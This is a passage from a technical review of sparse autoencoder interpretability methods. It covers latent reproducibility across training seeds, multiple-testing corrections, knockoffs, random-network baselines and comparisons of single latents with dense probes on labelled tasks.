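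Low stability doesn't prove that a latent is spurious either. Four latents for places where proteins bind zinc, and one for a short sequence called the HRD motif, had stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41. In proteins containing the HRD motif, its latent was active on 9 of the 23 copies in the data and nowhere else. The researchers checked whether these five latents belonged to a subspace that reappeared, as Gerasimov's account would suggest. They found no sign of it, but five latents are too few to settle the question. These SAEs also allowed 256 active latents for an activation with 384 entries, which may have made their latents less reproducible.

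Stability was more useful for deciding which latents to examine first. Among 141 rarely active latents, 12% passed a test of whether a language model could recognise what their examples had in common. Among the 17 with a stability of at least 0.5, 53% passed. However, a simpler statistic, the share of a latent's active positions that have the same amino acid, did better and didn't require extra dictionaries.

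A claim about one named latent can be tested more directly by running the same selection rule on the same labelled texts in several dictionaries and checking whether the selected latents match. If the original latent has a close counterpart in another dictionary but the rule selects a different latent there, the direction is reproducible but the selection isn't. If it has no close counterpart but another latent detects the concept equally well, the concept is detectable in both dictionaries and only the named latent is specific to one. None of these studies reports such a test for a safety concept. Jedryszek and Crook selected latents in one dictionary and then looked for counterparts, which tests only whether the direction reappears.

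### Making dictionaries reproducible

Jedryszek and Crook changed the training by adding a penalty on the squared weights of the encoder and decoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. In the dictionaries with 40 active latents per token, roughly 1,700 of 16,384 survived, so the number of reproducible latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small one without the penalty to compare.

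Without the penalty, their latents were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found that 64% matched in both other runs for the same model and layer. Differences in dictionary size, training length or data order might explain the gap. The penalty might help less when latents are already fairly stable.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a reproducible dictionary isn't enough. They prove that two SAEs can have the same decoder directions and equally good reconstructions but activate different latents on the same input. For example, if a dictionary has latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", one encoder can describe a blue square with the "blue square" latent alone, and another with "blue" and "square". A search for inputs that activate the "blue" latent would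 then find the blue square only with the second encoder, although the dictionaries are identical.

Their remedy requires that latents which are active on real inputs have nearly independent directions. Take any two inputs and the latents that are active on either of them. For every set of values $z$ on those latents, the decoder $D$ should roughly preserve length:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

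If this condition holds with a small $\delta$, the reconstruction is good, and the inputs are varied enough, separate training runs must give nearly the same dictionary and activations. The condition fails in the blue-square example because one direction is a sum of the other two.

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes, adding them one after another. The first lets activations be negative, so that one latent can cover two opposite directions. The second penalises violations of the condition. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that takes several steps. On simulated data the full version was almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active per token, the results were mixed:

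| SAE design | Average decoder similarity between runs | Overlap of active latents between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the Jaccard index of the matched latents active on a token. An overlap of 0.40 means that only about 23 of the 40 latents active on a token were the same, despite an average decoder similarity of 0.81. The simplest change produced most of the improvement. The full version had the lowest reconstruction error but was the least reproducible, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

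Another approach keeps the training method unchanged and combines the results of several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable latents. It was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent and slightly worse on two tests of interventions. This method removes many unreliable latents before anyone searches for a concept, but it could also remove ones like those for zinc binding, which were informative but appeared in only one dictionary.

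### Should consistency be a goal?

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that latents should reappear when a dictionary is retrained, and that researchers should routinely report how consistently they do. If each training run produces different latents, other teams can't replicate findings about them, and researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch. Song and colleagues also think people are too pessimistic about achieving consistency. They tuned several SAE designs for consistency on Pythia-160M, and TopK SAEs reached an average decoder similarity of 0.80 between matched latents from different runs. Closely matched latents usually had descriptions with similar meanings, but the descriptions had much less in common when similarity was below about 0.58.

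In their comparison, TopK was more consistent than the ordinary ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov's team. The disagreement may arise partly because the comparison's score averages over every latent, and its ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active latents that matched poorly. So the choice of measure can change which design looks more reproducible.

One objection to making consistency a goal is that an SAE only has to be useful, which doesn't require a unique decomposition. Song and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, but not for claims about causes or safety. That seems right for the claims at issue here. A team can use a latent to find suspicious transcripts as long as it works for that purpose. But if the team calls it the model's deception feature, results from a different seed could contradict that claim.

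A more serious problem is that dictionaries can agree across runs and still be wrong. Absorption lowers the training loss, so every run may learn the same general latent with the same gaps. Allowing fewer active latents makes dictionaries more stable, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing too few makes latents mix correlated features. A low consistency score can also mislead. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because different runs used the surplus latents differently.

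Averages over a whole dictionary also hide large differences between common and rare latents. In the TopK dictionaries that averaged 0.80, the most frequently active latents had a mean similarity of 0.96 across runs, and the rarest had 0.51. A latent for deception may well be rare in ordinary text, so a high average for the dictionary is weak evidence that this latent will reappear. A team that names such a latent should report how often it reappears.

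## Could the chosen latent be a chance finding?

Retraining a dictionary shows whether a latent reappears, but not whether it is related to the concept. A dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, so some will match almost any set of labels by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem.

### The best of 16,384 noisy scores

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and none of them is related to the concept. A researcher has $m$ texts with the concept and $m$ without, and ranks the latents by mean difference. If activations have variance 1, each score is pure error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/m}$. With $p$ independent latents, the median $s$ of the largest score satisfies

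$$\left(1-2\,Q\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2/m}}\right)\right)^{p} = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. For 16,384 latents, $s$ is about $4.09\sqrt{2/m}$.

| Texts per class | Best score from pure noise | AUC of that latent on the same texts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

With 100 texts per class, a latent picked in advance would score 0.58 or higher by luck about once in 24,000 tries. But if the researcher picks the best of 16,384 latents, we should expect a score of about 0.58 from noise alone. About 820 of those latents would also pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the researcher would have to require a score of about 0.66, compared with 0.28 for a single latent picked in advance. Increasing the dictionary to a million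 latents would raise the best noise score only from 0.58 to 0.70.

Real latents differ from this model in two ways. Correlated latents act like a smaller number of independent ones, which lowers the best noise score. Rarely active latents can look better by chance than the normal approximation suggests. If a latent is active on five of the 200 texts and unrelated to the concept, there is a 3% chance that all five contain the concept. Among 1,000 such latents, about 30 would look like detectors with no false positives.

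A researcher can allow for both by shuffling the labels at random, repeating the whole search, and recording the best score each time. If the chosen latent is not a chance finding, its original score should be higher than nearly all of these. The repeated searches take little computing once the activations are stored. If the texts come in groups, such as prompts from one template, the shuffling has to preserve the group structure.

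Chance also inflates the scores of relevant latents. Suppose 50 independent latents each have a true mean difference of 0.5. With 100 texts per class, the largest observed difference will be about 0.82 on average. A researcher who picks that latent has found a relevant one but overestimates its mean difference by more than 60%.

### What new texts correct

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one set of texts and score it on another. In the example with 50 relevant latents, the chosen latent's average score falls from 0.82 to its true value of 0.5 on the new texts. A latent chosen from pure noise has an average difference of zero there. The researcher is testing only one latent on the new texts, so the ordinary cut-off of 0.28 applies.

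Testing the chosen latent on new texts works only if those texts play no part in the choice. If a team tests 20 useless shortlisted latents on the same held-out texts and reports the best one, that latent's difference in the expected direction will average about 0.26, so the team needs a third set of texts for an unbiased score.

Testing the chosen latent on held-out texts corrects its score for selection bias, but doesn't show that it was the right latent to choose. Other latents may score equally well, the chosen one may track a confound present in both sets of texts, or it may fail on other kinds of text. A good held-out score also doesn't show that the model learned anything about the concept during training, since even an untrained network can produce activations that predict a label on new texts.

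### Synthetic copies as controls

A researcher who wants a list of all the relevant latents needs to limit how many are there by chance. Researchers usually do this by controlling the false discovery rate, the average share of false entries in the list. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced a method for controlling this rate, model-X knockoffs, in *Panning for Gold*. When they applied it to genetic data on Crohn's disease, they made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

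The method treats a latent as null if it adds no information about the label to what the other latents already provide. This is stricter than asking whether the latent is correlated with the label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Create a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every latent without looking at the labels. The copy of latent 2 must have the same correlation with latent 1 as latent 2 itself has. More exactly, swapping any latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of the whole table unchanged.
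2. Fit one model to the originals and copies together, such as a sparse logistic regression.
3. For each latent, subtract the size of the copy's coefficient from the size of the original's: $W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies the condition below, where $q$ is the target false discovery rate, and keep every latent with $W_j \ge t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

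*Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) explains why this works. A null latent and its copy are interchangeable, so its $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates the number of null latents with $W_j \ge t$.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the fraction can't meet a target of 10% unless at least ten latents pass. At that target, the method returns either ten or more latents or none, so it can't be used to certify one latent on its own.

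### Knockoffs for sentiment latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this method to a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. The texts were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because estimating the correlations reliably requires more sentences than latents. This cut didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it removed over 98% of the dictionary, including most rare latents. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 latents. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

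The guarantee depends on the copies, which Enkhbayar drew from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same means and approximately the same covariances as the latents. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas a normal variable can take any value, so swapping a latent with its copy visibly changes the table. Enkhbayar states that the guarantee does not assume normality, but in the abstract acknowledges using a Gaussian stand-in.

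This mismatch can produce false selections. Suppose the chance of a positive label jumps when latent A becomes active, then rises only slightly as A gets stronger. Suppose also that a binary latent N is on exactly when A is active. N is null because A's value determines whether N is on. But a linear model can use N to fit the jump, and a Gaussian copy that matches only N's correlation with A fits it less well. N will therefore tend to beat its copy, and the method may select it.

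A good deal of evidence suggests that knockoffs tolerate imperfect copies. Barber and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate rises only in proportion to the error in modelling each variable given the others. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) describes the procedure as remarkably robust in practice, and *ARK* (2023) proves that approximate copies can still reach the target rate if they are close enough to a valid set. But Barber and colleagues also point to heavy-tailed data for which copies that matched only the means and covariances failed. We don't yet know whether sparse activations are a similar case. Researchers could test this by generating artificial labels from known latents and counting the false selections. They could also build better copies by modelling the distribution from unlabelled activations, which they can collect in almost unlimited numbers.

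Near-duplicate latents also reduce the method's power. If two latents are identical, each adds nothing once the other is in the model, so both count as null even if they match the concept perfectly. The version of knockoffs in this study makes this worse because one number $s$ controls how much every copy differs from its original. If all latents have variance 1, each copy has a correlation of $1-s$ with its original, and $s$ can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. That eigenvalue approaches zero when some latents nearly duplicate others. A single pair with a correlation of 0.99 forces every copy to have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. It is then hard to distinguish any latent from its copy, even if that latent has no near-duplicate.

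The study's results suggest that some of the 383 latents the method didn't select are relevant. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, leaving at most 180 negative. If the copies are valid, about as many null latents should be positive as negative, so at most about 180 of the positive statistics should come from null latents. That leaves roughly 150 or more relevant latents, compared with the 129 selected.

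A negative statistic means that the copy happened to get the larger coefficient in this sample. About half of all null latents with a non-zero statistic should have a negative one, and the threshold uses these to estimate the number of errors. Enkhbayar instead interprets the most negative statistics, which go down to −0.445, as a sign that some latents are "actively misleading".

The paper reports that a classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, but this was on its training sentences. It is also unclear which classifier this was. The main text describes one fitted to all 512 latents and their copies, while a figure caption describes one that used only the selected latents. The difference matters because, on coin-flip labels, an ordinary linear classifier with 1,024 random columns would get about 72% of 4,096 training sentences right, and one with 129 columns about 57%. The penalty in the study's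 regression would lower these figures, and choosing the 129 columns on the same sentences would raise the second. Without accuracy on new sentences, we can't tell how much the latents really predict.

Even if we accept the 129 latents, they are evidence against treating any one of them as the model's sentiment latent, because under the method's definition each true discovery adds information that the other latents lack. A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over repeated datasets, so more than 10% of this list could be false, and the rate doesn't identify which entries are false.

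### Networks that have learned nothing

A latent can pass every test against chance and still reflect the input text rather than anything the model learned. Researchers check for this by running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) to SAEs trained on versions of those models with randomised weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, explanations for the trained and random versions scored about equally well. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

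Latents in random networks tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models, and that their result concerns only the average explanation score.

Critics of the finding gave a similar explanation. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that "active on this token" is the easiest kind of explanation to get right, so random networks score well on trivial latents. The commenter also notes that the control wasn't new. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had tried it on a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* and couldn't find sensible explanations for latents that responded to more than one token. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis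 of 3.5 million latents in five models, found that single-token latents are concentrated in the earliest layer. A late-layer latent for deception is therefore less likely to be an artefact of this kind, but a high explanation score isn't enough to rule that out.

Reproducibility can be a better guide, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents when they used an untrained GPT-2. But it also needs a baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds can stay within 1.5% of that of random dictionaries, even when reconstruction seems to have stopped improving.

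In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, keeping either the encoder or the decoder directions at their random starting values. In a third version, the decoder directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their starting values. For each of several concepts, such as sentiment or programming language, they picked the latent with the largest mean difference and measured how accurately it classified texts. In the main comparison, the constrained SAEs scored 0.69 and ordinary ones 0.72, where guessing would score 0.50.

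Some of these baselines are less random than they sound. A direction that can move until its cosine similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8 can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, close to the 0.7 that many researchers count as a match. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns when each latent should be active, so the frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for detection. With 225 active latents per token, the best latent in the frozen-encoder SAE reached 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the fully trained SAE. Picking the best of 73,728 random directions therefore gave three quarters of the trained latent's advantage over guessing.

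Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since with so many latents, some will match a concept by chance. This differs from the pure-noise example because the model's activations contain real information about sentiment. Some random directions capture part of that information, so their accuracy can hold up on new texts. A latent can therefore be accurate because there were many directions to choose from, not because the SAE learned it for the concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

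### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they hadn't corrected for multiple testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

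One such test repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_b$ the score on randomised network $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b: T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, provided the real network beats them all.

The paper applies this test to dense probes for sentiment on BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 randomised versions of the model. In cross-validation, probes on every layer of the real model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none of their results was statistically distinguishable from those on the randomised models. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Probes can succeed on random networks because information about the words survives random layers. This kind of accuracy therefore isn't evidence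 that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may have done so.

For an SAE latent, the full test would require training a new dictionary on every randomised network. The paper also lists alternatives that need less compute, including shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. A rotation preserves all the information in the activations but changes their directions relative to the encoder. If a search on rotated activations finds an equally good latent, the result doesn't depend on the directions the SAE learned.

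One objection, also raised against the goal of consistency, is that an explanation only has to be useful. The paper accepts usefulness as a goal but answers that measuring it also requires a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Another objection is that better methods will solve the problem, but the paper points out that many proposed improvements, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical corrections.

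A deeper problem the paper raises is that several explanations may fit equally well, no matter how much data researchers collect. In the paper's simplest example, two internal units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Either unit alone fully accounts for the output, and researchers can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation. The paper recommends reporting all the equally good explanations.

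Researchers who measured the uncertainty of circuits, the sub-networks responsible for a particular behaviour, have found that these explanations can be unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits in three language models, on tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Like a search for latents, their procedure scores many components, averages the scores over a dataset, and keeps the highest. When they repeated it on 100 bootstrap samples, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect, and in one case the overlap with a typical circuit was only 0.09.

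New datasets of the same kind gave a higher index of 0.79, so the bootstrap figure may exaggerate how much a replication would differ. The study also covers one family of search methods and three simple tasks. It counts every connection equally, so the most important parts of a circuit may be more stable than the whole.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average index of at least 0.8 across bootstrap samples before calling a circuit stable. If a search returns one latent, the winning latent would have to come first in about 89% of the samples to meet this guideline.

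## How much of the concept does one latent detect?

A latent can beat chance on every test and still detect only part of its concept. Researchers measure how much it misses by comparing it with a dense probe, a linear classifier trained on the whole activation vector, and by tracking how accuracy changes as they add more latents.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on Google's Gemma-2-9B, using their 113 sets of labelled texts. They took activations from layer 20, where ordinary classifiers did best, and trained on up to 1,024 texts per task. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen by mean difference. The ordinary methods were logistic regression on the whole activation and four alternatives, including nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

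One study tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes help someone who already has the ordinary methods. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best AUC on validation texts and recorded its AUC on separate test texts, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. When data were plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

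The team had expected little benefit in such easy conditions. They hoped that a few meaningful latents would help more when the data were poor, because a classifier with fewer inputs is less able to fit noise.

| Condition | What they varied | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95% of texts with the concept | No gain from adding SAE probes |
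| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe worse than logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | SAE probe worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, performance on validation texts doesn't reliably predict test performance, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On Llama-3.1-8B, they repeated all the experiments except those with shifted inputs and again found no advantage for SAE probes.

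Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the dense probe could also use all the tokens, with learned weights, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

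These results don't show that the best latent for a concept is the wrong one. The encoder computes latents from the activation, so they can't add information and usually lose some. A dense probe can also use confounds in the labels, so it could outscore a latent that tracked the concept perfectly.

### Reading the curve

Kantamneni and colleagues also plotted test AUC against the number of latents, from 1 to 512, in a dictionary of about 131,000. On almost every task, AUC kept rising as they added latents, usually fairly smoothly but with a sharp jump on a few tasks. For most of these labels, then, one latent leaves out information that others contain. Dictionaries with more active latents per token did better, while the total number of latents made little difference.

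The shape of such a curve can help to distinguish a concept with one good latent from a concept spread over many. Suppose $k$ latents each have a mean difference of $d$ and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, with a correlation of $r$ between any two. If their activations are normally distributed, the average of the $k$ latents has

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}\right)$$

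where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The table uses this formula for three cases. The other case is a concept split into four equal parts, with a latent for each part that is never active on anything else.

| Latents used | One good latent, the rest irrelevant | Sixteen near-copies ($d=2$, $r=0.9$) | Four separate parts | Sixteen weak, independent clues ($d=0.7$, $r=0$) |
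|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If detection improves sharply with the first latent and then stays flat as more are added, that supports the claim that one latent is enough to detect the concept. A slow rise means that the concept, or at least the label, is spread over several latents. To find out whether these latents detect separate parts of the concept or are each a weak clue to the whole, a researcher has to look at which texts each one activates on.

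The first two curves are almost the same, although one dictionary has a single best latent and the other has sixteen equally good ones. Near-copies add almost nothing to each other, so the difference doesn't show in the curves. It does show in the AUC of the second-best latent used alone, which is 0.50 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. When several latents do equally well alone, the choice among them is arbitrary, however accurate the chosen one is. A study that names a single latent should therefore also report the scores of the next-best latents on the same held-out texts.

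### A latent for living rooms, in English

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the top 128 latents one at a time and had GPT-4o describe the best one. Some of these latents matched the task closely. One for living rooms had an AUC of 0.999 for detecting the phrase "living room", and one for basketball had an AUC of 0.943 for identifying basketball players. On a task with questions about people's beliefs, the best latent reached only 0.638.

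Other latents scored well without detecting the concept itself. The best latent for headlines from the Obama years (AUC 0.782) responded to strings of numbers. The best latent for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing (AUC 0.816) responded mainly to full stops. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. A single latent was also the best detector for three different news topics, with an AUC of about 0.99 for each. It can't represent all three, and the researchers concluded that it was detecting text length.

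Texts from a different source can expose such latents. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the "living room" test texts into French and tested the eight latents with the largest mean differences again. Six of them were:

| What the latent responds to, according to its description | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Technical terms for computers and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
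| Locations and settings, especially indoors | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Parts of a house, such as upstairs or the kitchen | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

In English, the living-room latent is clearly the best, though the second-best latent's description has nothing to do with rooms. In French, four latents score nearly the same, and the one described as detecting laboratory equipment is slightly ahead. The researchers suspect that this description is wrong or that the French texts contain some other clue.

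The team also translated the phrase into 15 languages. The living-room latent was most active on the English version and wasn't active at all on the French one, which the English scores could not have shown. A more accurate name for the latent would be "the phrase 'living room' in English".

### Removing latents that look spurious

SAE probes may do poorly on shifted inputs because they rely on some spurious latents. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight latents on each of three tasks by how relevant their descriptions seemed, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a logical entailment task.

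In the third task, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, pruning evidently lowered AUC by 0.077. The main text says that AUC "increases" by this amount, but it also concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix and figure caption say that pruning failed.

On two of three tasks, a single well-chosen latent generalised better than the group. This is mildly encouraging for single latents, although o1 was given a description of how the test texts would differ, which someone building a monitor usually wouldn't have. The gains were also small compared with the drop in performance when the inputs changed. The main problem was that even the relevant latents didn't generalise to the new texts.

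A single latent can sometimes help find errors in a dataset's labels. One that responded to ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. But many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then the dense probe. All three had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the latent must have made more mistakes than the probes on the sentences whose original labels were right. Examining where logistic regression disagreed with the labels also led the researchers to suspect errors in them.

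### Current scores for single latents

The usual way to compare SAEs is a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SAEBench*. Its original probing test averages each latent's activation over a text, picks latents by mean difference, and covers 35 tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. A newer version uses the 113 tasks and fits its classifiers with more care. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both on one of Google's public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 65,000 latents:

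| Test | Accuracy with one latent | Accuracy with five latents | Smallest reliable difference with one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.035 |
| 113 tasks | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.004 |

The last column shows the smallest gap between two dictionaries' scores that is unlikely to come from random variation in the test. Going from one latent to five adds 0.13 on the original tasks, which suggests that concepts are spread over several latents, but only 0.04 on the 113 tasks. The dictionary is the same in both cases, so the shape of the curve depends heavily on the tasks and on how researchers fit the classifier.

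The scores are also a weak guide to which dictionary is better. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each, and each seed gave a different winner on the original one-latent test. Among these similar dictionaries, rankings with one latent were even negatively correlated with rankings with ten. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a new design that beats the available alternatives on *SAEBench*'s original tasks but improves only marginally on the 113 tasks.

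Artificial data allow a more direct check, because the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on such data and tested how well 16 latents could detect one of the true features. Accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, but the average cosine similarity between the latents and the true features they best matched ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Near-perfect detection is therefore possible even when the decoder directions don't closely match the true features.

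A steep first step may not even require a trained dictionary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds an untrained one from the unembedding matrix, the part of a language model that turns its final activation into a score for each possible next token. On four of *SAEBench*'s datasets, this dictionary achieved 92 to 100% of a trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and it matched the SAE when both used 50 units. Korznikov and colleagues had found something similar for single latents with random, frozen encoders. A steep first step is more convincing if the same search in an untrained dictionary doesn't produce one.

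Researchers can also make dictionaries more reproducible without lowering detection scores much. *Beyond SAEs* describes a method whose dictionaries agree better across seeds and score close to the strongest SAEs on the 113 tasks, with either one latent or five.

### The smallest set that is good enough

Instead of fixing the number of latents in advance, a researcher can look for the smallest number that detects the concept well enough. *ESSI* does this for SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images. For an object such as a bird, it labels each patch of an image as inside or outside the object and ranks the latents by how much more of the total activation they account for on that object than on others. It then searches for

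$$k^* = \min\{k \le 64 : \mathrm{acc}(\text{top } k) \ge 0.95\,\mathrm{acc}(\text{all latents})\}$$

where acc is the accuracy of a logistic regression on held-out images. If no set of up to 64 latents reaches the target, the method keeps 64.

If $k^*$ is 1, a single latent is nearly as good a detector as the whole dictionary. This is more useful to know than a raw accuracy, but how to interpret it depends on the accuracy of guessing. Suppose the full classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 and guessing would give 0.50. The target is then 0.855, which is 89% of the full classifier's advantage over guessing. But if the object covers only a tenth of the patches, a classifier that always answers "outside" is right 90% of the time. If the full classifier's accuracy were 0.94, the target would be 0.893, and always answering "outside" would meet it without using any latents. For rare concepts, a target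 based on AUC or on the advantage over guessing would be safer.

The set is also the smallest only for one ranking of the latents. *ESSI* considers the top one, the top two and so on, so it would miss a better pair further down the list. The paper compares its choices with those of three other selection methods by adding the chosen latents' directions to images. All four methods got identical scores for only 3 of 20 objects (frogs, rabbits and waterfalls). For each of the other 17, at least one method must have chosen different latents, so a small sufficient set is not necessarily the only one.

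### Concepts with many values

Most of these tasks have yes-or-no labels, but a concept such as "animals" has many instances, and a latent for mammals would miss the birds. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests how well different methods capture six such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It measures steering rather than detection, but it also measures coverage. The researchers move the model's activations towards random points in the region a method has found for a concept, then check whether the output mentions the concept, covers a variety of instances, reads fluently and still follows the instruction. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

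The SAE method used 1 to 16 latents, chosen by how well each one's activity matched the concept. On Gemma-3-1B, these latents scored 0.99 on average. Five methods that fit a flat region of several dimensions around the concept's average activation scored between 1.54 and 1.59. A single direction, the difference in mean activation between texts with and without the concept, scored 1.04.

Much of this gap comes from where each region is centred. The SAE's region was centred on zero, and the other five on the concept's average activation. Random points around that average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39 on this model. Random points did much worse on the three other models, so the directions matter too. Appapogu and colleagues provide good evidence that one direction is not enough for concepts like these, but weaker evidence that the latents' directions were poorly chosen.

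### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Some researchers accept the poor detection results but think the studies tested SAEs on the wrong task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers in the negative studies chose the concept beforehand. They argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody yet knows which concept to look for.

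The main example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. A dense probe can predict clicks but doesn't provide a list of candidate reasons.

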